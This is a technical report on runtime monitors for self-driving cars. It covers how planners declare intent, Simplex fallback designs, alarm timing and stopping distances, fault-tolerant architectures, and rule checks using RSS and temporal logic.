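# Runtime monitoring of autonomous vehicles and the use of the planner's declared intent

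## What a runtime monitor does and what a planner can tell it

A runtime monitor checks a self-driving car's plans or behaviour while the car drives, and can raise an alarm or trigger an intervention. Software engineers used runtime monitors long before self-driving cars. When a system was too big to prove correct in advance, they attached a small program that checked it for violations of a stated property as it ran. In a self-driving car, the most important program to monitor is the planner, which decides what the car will do over the next few seconds. A planner usually outputs its decision in some form before the car acts on it, so a monitor can use that output as well as observations of the road. How useful the output is depends on how the planner produces it.

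### The parts of a driving system

The traditional design is a chain of separate modules. Perception uses measurements from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) to identify objects, lane markings and traffic-light states. Localization estimates where the car is on its map and how it is moving. Prediction estimates where other road users will be in a few seconds. The planner uses all this to compute a trajectory, the controller converts it into steering and acceleration commands, and the actuators move the steering, throttle and brakes.

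In Autoware, for example, an open-source driving platform, mission planning picks the route, behaviour modules decide on actions such as lane changes and stops, and motion modules compute the exact path and speeds (*Planning component design*). *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes the same division across the field, with a behaviour planner picking a manoeuvre and a motion planner working out the trajectory for it. Autoware's planner usually outputs a ten-second trajectory that gives position, speed and acceleration every 0.1 seconds. It also sends turn-signal commands and the reasons for its current behaviour, such as the position of an obstacle that caused a stop.

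Autoware's *Control component design* places a gate after the controller. The gate selects one source of commands (the controller, a human operator or an emergency routine) and limits abnormal values such as a sudden steering change. An adapter then converts the generic command into pedal positions or brake pressure for the particular vehicle. This design is attractive to someone building a monitor because another program can read the messages passed at every boundary between modules.

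A vision-language-action model (VLA) removes most of those boundaries. It is one neural network that takes in camera images and text and outputs both text and a trajectory. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an open VLA that researchers have since studied heavily. The model takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and then produces 64 future waypoints spaced a tenth of a second apart.

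The explanation and the trajectory come from different parts of the network. A language model writes the explanation word by word. A smaller network, the action expert, then starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into a sequence of accelerations and curvatures. Simple equations of motion turn that sequence into positions. Over each 0.1-second step, the speed changes by the acceleration times 0.1, and the heading changes by roughly the curvature times the distance travelled. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the action expert has access at every layer to the language model's internal state, which covers both the explanation and the camera images. The trajectory can therefore depend on the explanation, but the architecture doesn't require it to or ensure that the two agree.

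The larger Alpamayo models run in data centres, and NVIDIA intends them as teachers for smaller models that fit in a car. One of these, Alpamayo 2 Edge, takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn camera pixels into a trajectory, according to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). A car at motorway speed travels four to five metres in that time, before any monitor has checked the trajectory.

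### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers test driving software in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads with a safety driver, but these tests can cover only a finite sample of the unlimited situations a vehicle could meet. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver when it wrote in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that finding every edge case on the road is impossible. It had earlier written in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that no amount of simulation, manual driving or supervised testing can replicate what the system meets when it is fully in charge. That argument favors whichever company has the most driverless miles, but the limits of sampling are real regardless of who describes them.

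Learned planners make the gap harder to close by inspection. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) points out that engineers write safety requirements in terms of vehicles, lanes and right of way, but a neural network's internals are not expressed in those terms. Software also changes after its developers have tested it. Autoware keeps its validation step independent of the planning modules because users swap those modules, and the step is meant to maintain a minimum level of safety when they do.

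This is why trajectories are also checked on the road. The *Trajectory Supervisor Module Documentation*, which covers a Python tool for rating planned trajectories, describes the purpose as reducing the risk from safety-critical behaviour that did not occur during development. Waymo uses a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a backstop when one fails.

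Engineers have to design and test a monitor in advance, so it too can meet situations they did not foresee. But its task is easier than the planner's. Checking whether a given path runs into a lorry is much simpler than finding a good path through a junction, so the monitor can be smaller and its designers can establish more about it. Some of that advantage is lost when the monitor is itself a large learned system. Waymo describes its validation layer as AI-based in one post, and in another, on the underlying model, it says that the component that generates trajectories also generates signals for validating them. This arrangement, like a shared camera or map, could allow a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables or misleads several components at once, such as the planner and the monitor. Waymo does not report in either post how often the layer blocks a trajectory or passes a bad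 one.

Any monitor can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or fail to raise one when something is (a miss). Making a given monitor more sensitive generally reduces misses but increases false alarms. False alarms can be dangerous on a motorway, where needless hard braking risks a collision from behind.

After an alarm, a fallback takes over driving the car. The fallback is a simpler controller or a stored plan, and the classic form of this arrangement is called the Simplex design. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the monitor predicts where a command will lead over a fixed number of future steps. If any predicted state is unsafe or makes the trip impossible to complete, the monitor rejects the command and substitutes cautious lane-following at reduced speed. A minimal risk manoeuvre goes further by bringing the car to a state of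 acceptably low risk, for example through a controlled stop. Autoware's gate accepts commands for such a manoeuvre in place of the ordinary controller's commands.

A monitor's alarm must be timely as well as correct, because an alarm that comes too late for braking to help is effectively a miss. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that monitors should trigger intervention before safety margins run out, allowing for delays in sensing, computing and actuation. At 25 m/s, a vehicle travels 12.5 metres during a total delay of half a second.

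### What the planner can announce

Declared intent is any information the planner outputs about its next actions. It comes in three forms, which differ a good deal in precision.

A manoeuvre label is a declaration from a fixed list, such as "keep lane" or "change lane left". *Alpamayo-R1*, whose list annotators used to mark up training data, has seven decisions about speed and eight about sideways movement, and allows at most one of each at a time. Its definitions are strict enough to test: lane keeping permits small offsets inside the lane but never crossing the line, while a lane change means moving completely into the adjacent lane. Comparing labels with motion takes little computation, but labels are coarse. For example, "change lane left" doesn't specify when the car will cross the line or how quickly.

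The planned trajectory is the exact sequence of positions and speeds the planner intends the car to follow. Because the controller acts on it, it is the declaration closest to what the car will actually do. However, it does not include the reason for the manoeuvre. A path that ends 3.5 metres to the left looks the same whether the planner is overtaking, avoiding debris or relying on incorrect lane markings.

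Stated reasoning is the text a language-based driving model generates to describe what it will do and why. One line that Yu and colleagues collected from an Alpamayo model reads "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane." The sentence contains a manoeuvre and a claim about the scene, and either could be wrong. Before a monitor can use the sentence, a program has to extract the manoeuvre from free wording, in which "move over" and "merge right" may mean the same manoeuvre. Alpamayo 2 Edge generates reasoning text only when needed, which NVIDIA presents as a way to save computation in routine driving, so a monitor that depends on the text needs a rule for what to do when there is none.

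Some models supply all three. In its guide to Alpamayo 2 Super, a model with 34 billion parameters, NVIDIA shows how to obtain a trajectory, a reasoning text and "meta-actions", its name for manoeuvre labels. It suggests that an evaluator can check the trajectory's geometry against the intent. In the sample code, however, one call to the model returns the trajectory with its reasoning, and a separate call returns the label. Both calls involve random sampling, so a mismatch between the label and the trajectory could come from the sampling alone.

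### Three checks on one motorway

A monitor can make three comparisons using the planner's declarations and the vehicle's motion. Each tests something different, so passing one does not mean passing another. A single example can illustrate all three.

A car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in the right-hand lane of a motorway with lanes 3.5 metres wide. Its planner declares either "keep lane" or "change lane left". Let *d* be the distance of the car's centre from the centre of its starting lane, positive to the left. The line between the lanes is then at *d* = 1.75 m, and the centre of the left lane is at *d* = 3.5 m. If the car is 1.9 metres wide, its left side reaches the line when *d* = 0.8 m.

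A lane change that takes five seconds uses 125 metres of road and moves the car only 3.5 metres sideways. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that stays perfectly in its lane ends up nearly eight metres to one side of its initial heading over that distance. Following a curve can therefore look like a lane change in raw coordinates, so *d* has to follow the lane and not the car's initial heading. Yu and colleagues measure trajectories against the lane on the map for this reason.

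A **safety check** tests whether a plan or motion is safe given the road and other road users, regardless of what the planner declared. Suppose the planner declares "change lane left" and plans that manoeuvre over five seconds, while another car approaches in the left lane, 30 metres behind and travelling at 35 m/s. The gap closes at 10 m/s and is gone in three seconds, when the car changing lanes is more than halfway across. A safety check that projects both cars forward raises an alarm. If the left lane is empty and the planner declares "keep lane" while its trajectory moves into that lane, to *d* = 3.5 m, a collision test passes the plan because there is nothing to hit. Something in the planner is still broken, and if the turn signal follows the declared label, it stays off.

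The **consistency check** tests whether the planned trajectory performs the declared manoeuvre. "Keep lane" permits *d* to reach 0.8 m and the trajectory goes to 3.5 m, so the check catches the undeclared lane change that the collision test let through. It passes the lane change in front of the faster car, because the trajectory matches the declaration. In the main comparison by Yu and colleagues, two of the nine unsafe trajectories from real models matched their stated reasoning.

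**Execution check.** A car can fail to follow a plan that is safe and consistent. The execution check tests whether the car's motion follows its declaration or planned trajectory, so it can't detect a failure until the car moves. Autoware's *Control Validator* contains a version that compares the car's heading with the heading of the nearest point on the trajectory, with one threshold for a warning and another for an error. Suppose the planner declares "keep lane" and plans *d* = 0 throughout, but a steering fault leaves the car pointing one degree to the left of the lane. It drifts sideways at 0.44 m/s and reaches the line in under two seconds. The deviation shows up in the measured heading but not in the plan.

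The same check fails if localization is wrong. If the estimated position is one metre to the right of the true one, the controller brings the estimate to *d* = 0 while the real car is at *d* = 1 m, with its left wheels over the line. A check that uses the same estimate measures no deviation. To detect the error, the monitor needs a second measurement that does not depend on the faulty estimate, such as the distance to the lane markings measured by a camera.

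## Choosing where the monitor sits and what happens when it raises an alarm

Detecting a bad plan is of little use unless the monitor can stop the car from following it and something else can then drive. A designer therefore has to decide what the monitor can veto, what fallback takes over after a veto, and how much the monitor may share with the planner. These decisions depend on one another. The less the fallback can do, the earlier the monitor has to raise its alarm, so that the fallback takes over while it can still handle the situation.

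### What the monitor can veto

A monitor between the planner and the controller rejects whole trajectories. If the planner outputs ten seconds of motion at a time, as Autoware's does, the monitor can find a conflict long before the car reaches it. It can also compare the trajectory with the manoeuvre label or reasoning that came with it. But it can't catch a fault in the controller, because the controller acts after the monitor's check.

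A monitor at the command gate, just before the actuators, covers the controller too. However, one steering command gives little information about where the car will be in five seconds, so the monitor has to predict the outcome with its own model of the vehicle. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* takes this approach, and its monitor also checks whether a command would lead into a restricted area or delay progress to the next checkpoint. The monitor can work with different kinds of planner, although the current implementation uses a rule-based one.

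Vetoes also differ in how long they last. That framework decides again at every step, so the planner regains control as soon as it proposes an acceptable command. The original Simplex design removes the planner from control permanently, so a single bad command ends the trip.

### The Simplex architecture step by step

Simplex pairs a complex controller that engineers cannot verify with a simple one that they can. Sha (2008) explains the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They can run the fast one under a time limit, prevent it from adding or deleting items, and check that its output is in order, which takes much less work than sorting. If the output is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always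 sorted.

Nobody can check a driving command for correctness in the same way. Sha's solution is a weaker check of whether the vehicle could still recover after the command. It rejects only commands that might make recovery impossible, so a clumsy command can still pass.

The advanced controller drives in normal conditions. In a self-driving car, this is the planner and the controller that follows its trajectories. The simple controller is the fallback. A decision module, which this report calls the runtime monitor, chooses between them. Engineers verify the decision module and the simple controller in advance and treat the advanced controller as untrustworthy.

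The **recovery region** is the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the vehicle safe. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of a rover whose simple controller only brakes, at a maximum deceleration *a*. From speed *v* it stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), so the recovery region contains every state in which that distance is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle. In general, the region must contain no unsafe state, and one step under the simple controller from any state in the region must lead to another state in it. If both conditions hold, a vehicle that is in the region when the simple controller takes over will stay there.

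**The switching rule** looks one update period ahead. The monitor switches to the simple controller if the advanced controller's next command could take the vehicle out of the recovery region before the following check. Waiting until the vehicle has left the region would be too late. Phan and colleagues list three ways to compute the rule:

- Shrink the region by the furthest the state could move in one period, and switch whenever the vehicle is outside the smaller region. This takes little computation but gives up some usable space.
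- Simulate one period ahead and check where the vehicle ends up. This works if the model of the vehicle is deterministic.
- Compute every state the vehicle could reach in one period and check whether any lies outside the region. This allows for uncertainty but can require more memory and processing than a real-time system has.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues), a second rover study, works out a complete switching threshold. The rover has to return to its last charging station before its battery runs out. At each check, the monitor adds up the most energy that one more period of driving could use (2.032 units), the energy to turn round (1.524), the energy to drive back over that period's distance (2.032) and the energy the rover has used since leaving the station. If the battery holds no more than this total, the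 rover turns back. In the simulation, it turned back with 29.07 of 100 units left and reached the station with 0.07. The calculation assumed no errors in the rover's motion or position. If the return had used 1 percent more energy than expected, the battery would have run out.

The same study shows why switching one component may not be enough. The rover's mission planner can decide to go back for a recharge, but only one of the rover's navigation controllers is guaranteed to get there within the energy budget, so when the mission planner switches to its fallback, the navigation component has to switch as well. A car has a similar dependency if its fallback decides to pull over but relies on the ordinary motion planner to find a path to the hard shoulder.

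**Returning control** to the advanced controller needs a stricter rule than the switching rule in reverse, or control could pass back and forth every few moments. Phan and colleagues propose either simulating the advanced controller for some number of steps and returning control only if it would trigger no switch, or waiting until the vehicle is a set distance inside the switching boundary. The exact number of steps or distance made little difference to how their systems behaved. A cautious rule can leave the safe controller in charge for long periods. This happened in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), where a Simplex controller kept a robot within 0.9 metres of its path but had a minimum dwell time of 12.45 seconds. A car on a motorway would cover more than 300 metres in that time.

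A planner that regains control may repeat its mistake if the scene hasn't changed. The *Neural Simplex* design retrains the neural controller while the simple one drives. That would be hard to justify in a road car, because the planner would no longer be the one its developers tested. In the retraining experiments, Phan and colleagues trained some neural controllers for an inverted pendulum behind a filter that replaced every unrecoverable action with a safe one, and trained others by penalizing such actions. When they ran all of them from 1,000 random starting states, the filtered controllers produced an unrecoverable action in every run, and the penalized ones produced none. A planner that trains with its monitor on may therefore come to depend on it, so developers should also measure how often the planner fails with the monitor off.

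Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, apply Simplex to lane changes in dense traffic. In their system, Simplex-Drive, the advanced controller is trained by reinforcement learning. The simple controller picks a velocity outside the velocity obstacles, the set of velocities that would lead to a collision with another road user. They prove the design correct, and in simulation it always stayed safe without losing performance, even when the learned controller strayed from safe behaviour. Such a proof depends on its model of traffic. The basic velocity-obstacle method assumes that other vehicles hold their current velocity, which is false when a driver brakes or swerves.

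### How early the alarm has to come

The rover's braking formula needs another term for a car, because time passes between detecting a danger and braking. If that delay is *t*, the stopping distance is

*D* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

The motorway car from earlier is travelling at 25 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 seconds before the brakes act and a deceleration of 6 m/s². It travels 25 × 0.3 = 7.5 metres during the delay and 625/12 = 52.1 metres while braking, or 59.6 metres in total. The alarm must come before the clear road ahead is shorter than that. A monitor that checks ten times a second should add the 2.5 metres the car covers between checks, which makes 62.1 metres.

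Overestimating the car's grip is a more serious error than slightly underestimating the delay. If the delay turns out to be 0.5 seconds, the car needs five more metres. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 111.7 metres, nearly twice the original distance. Speed also matters. At 35 m/s on a dry road the distance is 112.6 metres, so a fixed alarm distance that works at one speed can be far too short at another.

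The rover in the battery study avoids this problem because its designers assume it can stop instantaneously. Results from small, slow robots can show that a switching rule is logically sound, but they provide little evidence about whether a car could act on the alarm in time.

### Why stopping is not always safe

Suppose the alarm on the motorway is false and the road ahead is clear. Another car is following 25 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake at 6 m/s², the follower travels 37.5 metres further than the monitored car, which is more than the gap, so they collide. If the monitored car brakes at 3 m/s² and the follower still brakes at 6 m/s², the gap never falls below about 18 metres.

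Gentle braking requires an earlier alarm than hard braking, with 111.7 metres of clear road ahead instead of 59.6. This suggests a staged response in which the vehicle brakes gently at the longer distance and brakes hard only if the danger persists. The earlier alarms will more often be false, but a false alarm does less harm when the vehicle only brakes gently.

Where the car stops also matters. If an alarm comes halfway through a lane change, a car that brakes in a straight line blocks two lanes. A fallback that follows a lane has to choose which one. Choosing from the car's measured position and the traffic in both lanes would be safer than using the planner's manoeuvre label, because the label comes from the component that the monitor has just rejected.

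*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* uses cautious lane-following as one alternative to stopping, to keep the car safe while still giving it a chance to finish the trip. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* places fail-safe supervision, which ends the trip, at the highest level of the control hierarchy and associates it with problems such as severe sensor degradation or mechanical failure. A car that has lost its cameras, for example, shouldn't keep following its lane for long, even slowly.

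### Keeping the monitor separate from the planner

The guarantees of Simplex hold only if the advanced controller can't interfere with the components meant to contain it. Sha says engineers need to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the monitor or the simple controller, that both run on time, and that the simple controller works correctly under every fault the designers assumed.

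These properties are hard to ensure when a neural network shares an ordinary operating system with the monitor. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) point out in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* that neural networks usually run on Linux with large third-party libraries, all of which attackers can target. Graphics processors make the networks faster on average but make their response times highly variable. A monitor that waits behind the network for memory or processor time could raise a correct alarm too late.

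Nesti and colleagues run the neural networks and the monitor on the same chip but in separate virtual machines. The monitor's virtual machine also handles sensing, actuation and the backup controller, typically on a real-time operating system. A hypervisor, a small program beneath both operating systems, controls access to the hardware. It divides up the cache and reserves memory bandwidth so that heavy work by the networks can't take the resources the monitor needs. They tested the design on an inverted pendulum and on a small rover with a camera and lidar, and found that the fallback prevented faults caused by the learned component. For the rover, the monitor used limits on quantities such as speed and distance to obstacles.

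Separate computers would isolate the monitor more completely than two virtual machines on one chip, but they would take up more space, weigh more and use more power. The virtual machines share a power supply and silicon, so a hardware failure could disable both. Neither arrangement gives the monitor independent information. If the planner's perception misses a lorry and the monitor reads the same list of objects, the monitor will miss it too.

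A backup controller with a different design can protect against mistakes in the main controller's control laws, whereas a second copy of the main controller protects only against a broken computer. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is sophisticated and was new with that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. Self-driving cars have no fallback with a comparable record, so their designers have to rely more on simplicity and proof. *Certified Control* (2021) instead has the monitor check a certificate justifying the proposed action.

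### Four designs for a motorway pilot

*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compares four complete arrangements of planners, monitors and fallbacks for a Level 4 motorway pilot, a system that drives without human supervision under defined conditions. In each design, two identical copies of a simple voter or selector decide which commands reach the actuators.

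**Triple redundancy with voting** uses three complete driving systems, each with different software. The voters treat two outputs as matching if they are similar enough, since correct systems can choose slightly different paths. If no two outputs match, the car performs a stored minimal risk manoeuvre. However, if two systems stop producing output, the voters accept the third system's output without checking it.

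**Doer/checker/fallback by channel** divides the work among a doer that drives, a fallback that continuously prepares a minimal risk manoeuvre, and a checker that tests the outputs of both against its own model of the surroundings. The selectors send the commands they receive back to the checker, which compares them with the commands the doer and fallback sent. This catches a fault in which the checker approves one trajectory while the selectors receive another. Any monitor that works from a planned trajectory needs some protection of this kind.

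In **doer/checker/fallback by layer**, the doer and the fallback each have their own checker. A primary layer handles ordinary driving, and a second layer stops the car if the primary layer fails. If the second layer fails first, the primary layer can keep driving.

**AD-EYE** has a main channel for ordinary driving and a second channel that contains a monitor and a fallback. The monitor uses a simplified perception system to set limits on the conditions in which the main channel may operate. If the main channel violates these limits, the fallback takes over and performs a manoeuvre based on paths that engineers validated in advance. No component checks the fallback's output while the car is driving.

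Drago and colleagues model how these systems fail over time. They assume that each complex component, such as a planner or checker, fails at a constant rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours on average. Simple components fail at 10⁻⁶ per hour and only by going silent. They assume no repairs. In the baseline, 87.5 percent of complex-component failures are independent and the rest are common-cause failures. When a complex component fails, it gives wrong output 30 percent of the time and otherwise goes silent. The stored minimal risk manoeuvre succeeds 85 percent of the time, so about one in seven fails.

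The paper presents its results as graphs and cautions that they support comparisons rather than predictions. In the table, "safety" is the probability that the system avoids an unsafe state for up to 35,000 operating hours. "Long-run outcome" is the probability that it ends in a safe stop if it runs until it fails.

| Design | Safety up to 35,000 hours | Mean time in operation | Long-run outcome |
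|---|---|---|---|
| Triple redundancy | Good if correct systems rarely disagree, worst of all if they often do | Longest with low or medium disagreement, shortest with high | More unsafe endings when disagreement is rare |
| Doer/checker/fallback by channel | Steady, and second-highest by the end | Short | Second most likely to end safely |
| Doer/checker/fallback by layer | Highest, but declines over time | Below triple redundancy with low or medium disagreement | Similar to triple redundancy with low disagreement |
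| AD-EYE | Below both doer/checker/fallback designs | Short, but retains service better than the channel design | Most likely to end safely |

The layered design does best on one safety measure and poorly on the other because it keeps driving after some failures. This keeps the car in service but leaves it less able to handle a later failure. The channel design begins an emergency manoeuvre after any single failure, so it spends little time in a weakened state.

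The 35,000-hour results are more relevant for most builders. A private car used for two hours a day would take 48 years to reach that figure, and a robotaxi running 16 hours a day would take six. Real operators would also repair a failed component long before the next one failed, which removes much of the added risk of continuing to drive after a failure. The comparison therefore favours the layered design for a vehicle that is repaired promptly, provided that the assumption of equal failure rates is realistic. It may not be, since a simplified monitor like AD-EYE's could well fail less often than a full planner.

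How well voting works depends heavily on how often working systems disagree. The model covers rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ per hour, and at the highest rate, triple redundancy has the lowest safety and the shortest time in operation. Each disagreement triggers the stored manoeuvre, which sometimes fails. Learned planners could easily disagree more than once in 10,000 hours, the model's highest rate, for instance when one passes a parked van and another waits behind it. The tolerance for matching outputs would have to be wide enough to allow such differences but narrow enough to reject a dangerous path.

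As a larger share of failures produce wrong output rather than none, the layered design shows the clearest shift towards unsafe endings, because undetected faults can accumulate. AD-EYE and the channel design stay in operation longer, in AD-EYE's case partly because a faulty fallback goes unnoticed until the car needs it. Changing the success rate of the stored manoeuvre between 75 and 95 percent affects these two designs most, since they use it more often.

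Drago and colleagues vary the independent share of failures from 80 percent (in their parameter table) or 85 percent (in their text) to 95 percent. Surprisingly, a larger share of common-cause failures makes every design last longer and barely changes how likely it is to end safely. The model's arithmetic explains much of this. With three complex components, a failure rate λ and an independent share *p*, independent failures occur at 3λ*p* per hour. If joint failures occur at λ(1 − *p*), the total is λ(1 + 2*p*). As *p* falls from 0.95 to 0.80, the total falls from 2.9 to 2.6 failures per 100,000 hours, because a smaller number of joint failures replaces some of the separate ones.

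The model covers only components that break and stay broken, so it does not show that common-cause failures are harmless. A planner and monitor with no faulty components could both fail to recognize an overturned lorry, and they could repeat the error every time they encounter one. If both are neural networks trained on similar data, the share of joint errors might also be far higher than 20 percent.

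### Designs that companies have described

Industrial designs use the same building blocks, but companies publish few of the details needed to compare them. TTTech Auto's *Fail-operational architecture for highly automated driving unveiled* describes a design, developed with the chipmaker Infineon, that has a main "Doer" computer and a separate fallback computer. The company presents the design as suitable for motorway pilots, valet parking and autonomous lorries. TTTech Auto has an interest in how such designs compare, and it employs two of the Drago study's five authors.

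The Mercedes-Benz DRIVE PILOT has redundant braking and steering so that the car remains controllable when a component fails, according to the review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*. A fallback computer needs this redundancy because its commands are useless if the only brake actuator has failed. The review warns that redundancy adds cost and weight, and that the logic for handing over between redundant systems can also fail. It says research on algorithms tends to neglect this problem.

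Waymo's onboard validation layer acts as a checker, but it relies partly on signals from the trajectory generator, so it is less separate from the doer than the checkers that Drago and colleagues model.

TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* gives a target of about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for a complete Level 4 system, or one in roughly ten thousand years. That is a thousand times lower than the 10⁻⁵ per hour that Drago and colleagues assume for a single complex component, so a system made of such components could reach it only through redundancy. Joint failures limit how much redundancy can help. If 12.5 percent of component failures are common-cause, joint failures occur at 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 125 times the target. Even if only one in ten of these were dangerous, the rate would be more than 12 times too high. If every joint failure counts, the common-cause share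 must be at most 0.1 percent to meet the target, but the lowest share in the Drago study is 5 percent.

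## Checking a planned trajectory before the car drives it

A monitor that can veto a trajectory needs an exact definition of an acceptable one. The car's own motion is fairly easy to test, because the trajectory specifies it. The motion of other road users is harder, because nobody knows what they will do, so every method has to make assumptions about it. Assumptions that are too optimistic let dangerous plans through, and assumptions that are too pessimistic make the car stop when nothing is wrong.

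### A minimum following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), under which a car should never cause an accident and should be careful enough to compensate for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. They rule out absolute safety because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot ensure that no surrounding vehicle will hit it. They turn five common-sense rules, including not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas that a computer can check.

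The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum gap between two cars in the same lane. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes some time to respond, may be accelerating in the meantime, and then brakes less hard than the front car. The minimum gap is

*G* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

where:

- *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* is the speed of the front car
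- *ρ* is the rear car's response time
- *a* is the rear car's greatest possible acceleration during that time
- *b* is the least braking the rear car will apply afterwards
- *B* is the hardest braking expected from the front car

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 12.5 metres during the response time, plus 0.25 metres from accelerating. It then needs 84.5 metres to stop from 26 m/s. The front car stops in 39.1 metres, so the minimum gap is 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1 = 58.2 metres.

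Manas and colleagues mention a German rule of thumb that a "sufficient distance" in metres is half the speedometer reading in km/h, which gives 45 metres at 90 km/h. A car following at 50 metres would satisfy this rule but fail the RSS check with these parameters.

The required gap depends most on the braking values. If the rear car could also rely on braking at 8 m/s², the gap would shrink to 15.9 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, it would grow to 97.3 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. A high value of *B* covers more real events, but a car that treats every vehicle ahead as stationary can't take part in normal traffic. They want regulators to help set the values. The guarantee fails if the front car can brake harder than assumed. If it can brake at 10 m/s², for example, the required gap is 66 metres, so a car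 following at 58.2 metres is too close.

When the gap falls below the minimum, RSS requires the rear car to start braking at *b* or harder within *ρ* seconds and to continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs for traffic in the same and opposite directions. The car can work out its response to each vehicle separately and then apply the strictest one, which keeps the computation small.

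A monitor checks a plan by evaluating the formula at every point on the trajectory, using the predicted positions and speeds of the other vehicles. In the earlier lane-change example, the monitored car pulls out in front of a faster car. It then becomes the front car, and the follower, travelling at 35 m/s, would need a gap of 140.7 metres with the same parameters. The gap is only 30 metres when the manoeuvre starts, so the plan fails the check.

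### Traffic rules as formulas

Many traffic rules depend on order and timing. Temporal logic can express them because it adds operators such as "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" (U) to ordinary logic. One version, signal temporal logic, works with measured quantities and gives each plan a **robustness**, the margin by which the plan meets or breaks the rule.

Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *REDriver*, use a language based on this logic for Chinese traffic law. Slightly simplified, their rule for red lights is:

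□((light is red ∧ distance to stop line < 2 m ∧ not turning right) → ◇[0,3] speed < 0.5 m/s)

In words, whenever the light is red and a car that isn't turning right is within two metres of the line, the car must slow to below 0.5 m/s within three seconds. A program computes the robustness from the inside of the formula outwards:

- A comparison scores its margin, so "speed < 90" scores 90 minus the speed.
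- "Equals" scores minus the difference between the two values, so its best score is 0.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the lowest score of its parts, and "or" takes the highest. "If A then B" means "not A, or B".
- "Always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" takes the highest within its interval.

A plan with a top speed of 85 km/h therefore meets a limit of 90 km/h with a robustness of 5. For the red-light rule, Sun and colleagues use a plan that approaches a stop line 44 metres away:

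| Time (s) | Distance to stop line (m) | Planned speed (m/s) | Light | Robustness up to this time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.00 | 7.01 | Green | 42.00 |
| 2 | 30.66 | 6.13 | Yellow | 28.66 |
| 4 | 19.17 | 5.44 | Yellow | 17.17 |
| 6 | 8.15 | 5.09 | Yellow | 6.15 |
| 8 | −0.75 | 3.89 | Red | 0 |

For the first six seconds, the robustness is the distance to the line minus two metres, because the car isn't yet close enough for the rule to apply. At eight seconds, the light is red and the car is past the line and still moving, so the robustness is 0, which counts as a violation.

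Because "light is red" can never score above 0, the car could cross the line at 20 m/s and still score 0, which looks like a narrow miss. The score also changes units, from metres in one part of a formula to metres per second in another. Before setting an alarm at a robustness of 1, a designer has to work out what 1 means in each rule.

### Checking a sequence of manoeuvres

A monitor can apply temporal logic to manoeuvres as well as to exact positions. Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll (2019), in *From Specifications to Behavior*, record only whether the car is behind (*b*), left of (*l*), right of (*r*) or in front of (*f*) each other road user, and whether it is on a pedestrian crossing. They then formalize three rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. The ban on overtaking on the right, which doesn't apply in congested traffic, becomes

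¬congested → □¬(*b* ∧ ○(*b* U *r* U *f*))

where ○ means "at the next step". The formula forbids any sequence in which the car starts behind a vehicle, moves to its right and ends up in front. "Behind, right, right, front" breaks the rule. "Behind, behind, right, behind" doesn't, because the car drops back again.

The number of possible sequences grows quickly. In a simulated scene with one other road user and a pedestrian crossing, four seconds of driving in half-second steps produced 75,441 sequences, of which 35,531 satisfied the rules. One check took around 22 milliseconds per road user, so checking every sequence in turn would take about half an hour. Esterle and colleagues used a general-purpose tool that wrote a file to disk for every check, so a purpose-built program should be much faster. A monitor also needs far less computation than a planner because it can check only the sequence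 the planner has chosen.

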